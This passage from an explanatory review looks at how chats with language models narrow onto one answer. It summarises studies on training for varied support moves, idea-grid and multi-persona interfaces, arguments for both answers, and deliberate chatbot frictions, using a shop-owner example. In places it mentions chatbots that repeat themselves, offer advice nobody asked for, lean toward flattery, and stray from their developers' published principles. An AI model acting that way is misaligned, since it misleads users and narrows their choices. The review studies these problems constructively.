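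Wan and colleagues' training method doesn't need correct answers. At each step of a task, a model chooses one action after reading a long history and another after reading a short one, and training teaches it to prefer the second. Combined with regular clearing, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama 3.1-8B's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

Both methods help a model abandon an earlier answer or habit, which is different from helping it consider several answers. Chen and colleagues' reward could even narrow the range of answers to open questions, because it favours whatever the model would most probably write in a single reply, and first answers are already narrow. In the shop example, the reward might pull the final answer back to a list of common causes, which would help if the list included the roadworks, but it might equally favour the model's usual explanation for falling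 sales. The researchers tested only tasks with definite requirements, so they could not see either effect. They also point out that the method cannot make a model perform better than it already can with a complete instruction.

### Training for a variety of moves

Zhan and colleagues trained directly for variety in emotional support conversations. In earlier logs of such conversations, the probability that a move, such as giving advice, recurred in the next reply was 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.27 for people.

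Part of this gap probably comes from reply length. In a separate test, two small models used about 4.5 of the ten moves in each reply, while people used about 2. If each reply were independent of the one before, these numbers would give average repetition rates of about 0.45 for the models and 0.20 for people. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the models were much more likely to use a move if the previous reply contained it.

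The training method is called MINT, like the unrelated diagnosis benchmark described earlier. Its most successful version uses the reward

R = Q + D_KL

Q is a score for the quality of the support, given by a model trained on preferences between counselling replies. D_KL is the KL divergence introduced earlier, here between the mix of moves in the new reply and the mix in the previous one. The method generates eight replies at a time and rescales both terms to run from 0 to 1 within each group. A second version, R = Q + 0.5(D_KL + H), also rewards variety within a single reply by adding H, the entropy of its moves.

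The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. A language model rated empathy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Words per reply | Moves per reply | Repetition | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to be empathic | 75 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Instruction that lists the moves already used | 73 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Training with Q alone | 205 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Training with Q + D_KL | 170 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
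| Training with Q + 0.5(D_KL + H) | 183 | 7.7 | 0.72 | 4.08 |

Training with Q + D_KL reduced repetition and raised empathy, each by about a quarter. Training with Q alone produced nearly all of the gain in empathy, so D_KL mainly prevented the rise in repetition that comes with training for quality. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also became more empathic, but its repetition stayed at 0.51. For both models, listing the moves already used brought repetition down to 0.40 without training. Training also more than doubled the length of replies, which someone in distress may not welcome.

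Another method rewarded varied word choice as well as quality. Repetition stayed at 0.57 in the larger model and rose from 0.51 to 0.63 in the smaller one. More varied wording does not by itself lead a model to do anything different in its next reply, just as added randomness did not widen Kong and colleagues' conversations.

The test made variety easier to achieve than in a real conversation. The model always read the human supporters' original replies instead of its own, so it didn't have to break a pattern it had started. The reward also compares each reply only with the previous one, so a model could earn it by alternating between two sets of moves.

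Varying the moves could give people more chances to offer missing explanations, though it does not itself restore them. After training, the larger model's rating for encouraging people to say more rose from 1.6 to 4.9, and it gave less unrequested advice. If the shop owner's chatbot had asked what else changed in the spring instead of offering another tip on discounts, she might have mentioned the roadworks. But it could just as well have asked her five different questions about prices, and the reward does not distinguish those from the question about the spring.

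## Changing the interface and the user's part

By turn 10 of the shop conversation, the five explanations are several screens above the box where the owner types, which sits directly below the model's newest tip on discounts. An ordinary chat also has a single thread, so if she pursued the roadworks and the prices side by side, messages about one would keep interrupting messages about the other. She can ask for a small change to the last answer in a few words, but to return to an earlier option she has to scroll up to find it, describe it again and leave the current plan unfinished. Her follow-ups therefore tend to refine the same branch, even if the model never flatters her.

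*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in image generation. A chatbot produces a finished picture at once, and the user then adjusts that picture instead of considering others. Nine of the 24 participants complained that ChatGPT's single thread made it hard to keep track of earlier ideas or return to them. These complaints come from interviews, so they show that people notice the problem, but they don't measure how much it narrows people's thinking.

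### Separate stages for finding and refining ideas

Wen and colleagues built an alternative called HAICo, which has two modes. In the divergent mode, the user describes a task, such as a poster that encourages students to spend less time on their phones. Before making any poster, HAICo shows a grid of nine cards, each with a different idea. The user can edit the cards, add her own or ask for more. To generate the ideas, HAICo prompts the model to draw on distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet culture.

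In the convergent mode, the user picks an image and types what she wants to change. HAICo turns her request into menus with several options each, and she chooses from them before HAICo makes a new version. Each idea has its own tab, so she can go back to the grid without losing her work.

The 24 participants, 21 of whom worked or studied in computing, each made posters on one topic with HAICo and on another with ChatGPT. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same image models. The researchers counted an idea as explored if the participant turned it into at least one image.

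| Measure | HAICo | ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas explored | 2.88 | 2.04 | screen recordings |
| Refinement prompts per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 | screen recordings |
| Average distance between a person's finished posters | 0.48 | 0.36 | image embeddings |
| Novelty of the posters (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 2.41 | five raters |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 81 | 64 | self-report |
| Learned something new (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 3.12 | self-report |

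People explored about 40% more ideas with HAICo, which is less than one extra idea per session. The raters found posters made with HAICo more novel but not significantly more useful. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, but they did not know which system had produced each poster.

The fall in refinement prompts is weak evidence that people were less attached to their first image. A HAICo user can type one prompt and then make several versions by choosing different menu options, so she may refine an image just as much with fewer prompts. Ten participants also said that ChatGPT's changes were unpredictable, and some of their extra prompts were probably attempts to repair unwanted changes.

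The study compared two complete systems, so it can't show whether the grid, the tabs or the menus made the difference. A separate test of the grid's instructions found that asking for distant associations produced more varied ideas than asking for creative and diverse ones. A few participants who had used HAICo first also began their ChatGPT session by asking for ideas, so people may be able to use part of the method without a new interface.

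Like the cumulative counts described earlier, the count of ideas does not show whether participants later forgot any of them. Posters also differ from explanations, because a designer can use whichever card she likes best, whereas the shop owner has to find out which explanation is true. A grid of the shop owner's five explanations would keep the roadworks in view, but she would still need to ask when they began.

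### Several named viewpoints

*Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiColleagues, a system that gives each viewpoint a name and a face. The user chooses several AI colleagues, such as a market analyst and a user researcher, who discuss her problem with her and each other. After each message, she can reply, let the discussion continue or call a facilitator. The facilitator summarises the conversation and asks whether to keep exploring or start narrowing down.

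Twenty people worked on a problem of their own choice, spending about ten minutes with MultiColleagues and ten with ChatGPT. Both systems used GPT-4o. In interviews, participants said that separate speakers made it easier to remember viewpoints, follow them up and combine them. One said, "when I want to go deeper, I clearly know which one to talk to." Nobody tested whether participants remembered more viewpoints or returned to them more often.

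The main measure from the conversation logs was a branching ratio, the number of subtopics per main topic in what each participant had written. GPT-5 identified the main topics and subtopics. The ratio averaged 6.45 with MultiColleagues and 3.50 with ChatGPT. Quan and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as people pursuing more lines of thought in parallel.

But the ratio can also rise when a conversation narrows. If each explanation is a main topic and the shop owner makes three points about prices and three about the roadworks, her ratio is 3, but it is 6 if all six points are about prices. Participants also wrote about twice as many words with MultiColleagues (105 against 51), which left more room for subtopics.

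The noun count has a similar problem. Participants used 2.05 nouns per minute with MultiColleagues and 1.26 with ChatGPT, which the researchers take as a sign of richer thinking. But participants also wrote more words per minute with MultiColleagues (8.1, compared with 5.1), so about one word in four was a noun with either system. The logs are evidence that people contributed more, but not that they considered a wider range of ideas.

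The evidence that the ideas were better comes from the participants, who rated the quality and novelty of their own ideas at 5.95 out of 7 with MultiColleagues and 4.97 with ChatGPT. When GPT-5 scored the conversations for originality, the difference was small and not significant (3.78 against 3.59 out of 5). Some participants also found the discussion hard to keep on course, and several preferred ChatGPT for working out the details.

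Different names do not guarantee different views, because the same model writes all the messages. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, giving the speakers different personalities did not measurably widen the conversations. In the shop example, a colleague who specialised in streets and traffic might well bring up the roadworks again at turn 10. But the owner would have to choose that colleague at the start, and if she already suspected that her prices were the problem, she might pick a pricing expert instead.

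### Arguments for both answers

An interface can also present the case against the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each person answered four difficult questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then revised their estimate. Half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer before the discussion.

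Participants knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers asked it directly beforehand, it chose the right answer to three of each person's four questions. On average, people who saw the two arguments multiplied their odds on the model's choice by about 3, compared with about 5 for those who did not see them.

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. But when the model's choice was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation.

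A benefit limited to the model's mistakes is easy to miss in an overall score. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 16 percentage points on those would raise overall accuracy by only 4 points, the size of the difference between the two groups. The arguments would be more valuable with a model that made more mistakes, or where a single mistake had serious consequences.

The arguments also made participants' probability estimates less accurate. The Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Participants who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, which usually helped because the model was right three quarters of the time. Encouraging people to keep considering an alternative can therefore make their beliefs less accurate when the evidence favours the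 leading answer.

Participants' questions also mattered. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original choice was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the discussion. In another 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Such questioning would help less with a model that is consistently wrong.

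Recchia and colleagues also had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of them received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Telling the shop owner to look things up may therefore not be enough to correct a mistaken explanation.

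Arguments for both answers could help the owner choose between prices and roadworks, but they would not reveal an explanation that nobody had named.

### More work for the user

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, made chatbots deliberately less convenient. Their 24 participants wrote eight short texts of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that each added an obstacle. Some obstacles hid the reply or demanded a long prompt. Three are more relevant to narrowing:

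- **Elenchus** replies only with questions, many of which challenge the user's assumptions.
- **User Echo** has the user write a tentative answer before the model gives its own.
- **Less is More** limits each reply to one sentence.

Elenchus had the largest effect on how much of their text people remembered. The average recall score was 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 with Elenchus, close to the 0.88 for texts people had written alone. Participants also rated their sense of ownership at 4.25 out of 5, up from 2.00. But they needed about 6.1 minutes per text instead of 3.2, longer than with no chatbot.

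Participants' reactions depended on what they wanted. One liked the questions because they were "giving directions on what you can think about." Another had already chosen a position and wanted information to support it, so found more questions frustrating. When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly, or one with obstacles they could turn off. Some had already found ways around the obstacles, including one who typed long strings of repeated letters to meet a minimum prompt length.

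The study did not measure how many ideas people considered, and people can remember an argument without considering alternatives to it. A stronger sense of ownership might make people less willing to abandon a wrong answer, though nobody tested this. The experiments by Maier and colleagues described earlier provide better evidence that questions can preserve variety, but their results were mixed.

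User Echo may be useful for a different reason. If the shop owner writes down her explanations before the model comments, its remark about price rises can't influence that first list. Less is More led people to send about six messages instead of two, and one participant used them to ask separately about the advantages and disadvantages of nuclear power. Someone else could just as easily send six messages about only one side.

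### When to reopen a settled question

The participant's request for supporting information was reasonable, and a model that kept questioning their position would have wasted their time. But a user who has overlooked something important can't ask the model to mention it. Developers' published principles support both concerns.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI asks for good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, combined with faithfulness to what people intend. Another of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves." When OpenAI introduced an earlier version, it endorsed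 helping people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions."

In the shop conversation, faithfulness to the owner's intentions could mean finishing the sale plan she asked for, or it could mean reminding her of the roadworks because her underlying goal is to recover her sales. Human agency supports the reminder, since she can't choose between explanations she has forgotten, but it also supports letting her decide when she has heard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the document's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

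Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its model guidelines, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its model Claude, and warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals."

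Part of the disagreement is about what counts as settled. If the owner had checked the dates and dismissed the roadworks, raising them again without new information would disregard her judgment. But in the original conversation the roadworks just stopped coming up, so a reminder would not overrule a decision she had made.

The rest depends on costs. Wen and colleagues cite a framework by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in which a system should take more or less initiative depending on how clear the user's goal is, how uncertain the situation is and how much an interruption costs. A simple version of this idea is that a review is worthwhile if

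p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the current answer is wrong, q is the chance that a review would reveal the mistake, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose an unnecessary sale would cost the shop £2,000, there is a 30% chance that prices are not the problem, and a review would reveal this half the time. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × £2,000, or £300, which is well worth a ten-minute review. For the choice of a birthday menu, L is close to zero, so the model should probably help without a review.

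A second review immediately after the first would have a much smaller q, because nothing new has been learned. This favours one review before an expensive step over expressing doubt in every reply. The hardest number to estimate is p. If the conversation has narrowed without good reason, both the owner and the model will probably underestimate the chance of a mistake, and they may skip the review when they need it most. Setting a fixed time for the review avoids relying on their confidence.

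### A list of explanations at turn 10

As an untested illustration, suppose the interface shows a list beside the chat, with the original question, "Why did sales fall?", at the top. The owner writes down her explanations before the model comments. Whenever she or the model rejects one, they record the fact that counts against it and the turn in which that fact came up.

Suppose also that she mentions at turn 5 that sales were already well down in May. At turn 9, she asks how to announce the discount. Before answering at turn 10, the model goes through the list of explanations with her. Any explanation that has dropped out of the conversation without a recorded reason is treated as possible again.

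| Explanation | Before the review | Reason for rejection | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise in March | live | none | live |
| New competitor | not mentioned since turn 2 | none | live |
| Roadworks | not mentioned since turn 2 | none | live |
| Wet summer | rejected | sales were already down in May (turn 5) | rejected |
| Weaker range of stock | not mentioned since turn 2 | none | live |
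| Something not on the list | never discussed | none | live |

The model could then ask in which week sales dropped and whether shoes whose prices stayed the same sold any better. If those shoes sold as well as before, the price rise becomes a more likely cause, and she has better reason to return to the sale plan. If all shoes sold worse from the week the roadworks began, signs for the detour may be a better use of her money.

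She might also prefer to go ahead without checking. The list would then record that she chose to proceed, not that she rejected the other explanations, because her choice is not evidence against them. To respect her decision, the model would not raise them again unless a new fact made one of them more likely.

A recorded reason also makes a rejection easier to question. The figures for May show that the wet summer did not start the decline, but rain could still have made it worse. If sales dropped again in July, she could reopen that row without rereading the whole conversation.

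The method would fail if the model filled the third column with phrases such as "seems less likely", because these are opinions, not facts. Asking it to look for counterexamples, which helped some models in the number game, might make the reasons more reliable. The last row is only a reminder that the list may be incomplete. To discover the broken card reader, the owner or the model would still have to ask an open question, such as whether anyone had recently left the shop without buying shoes they wanted.
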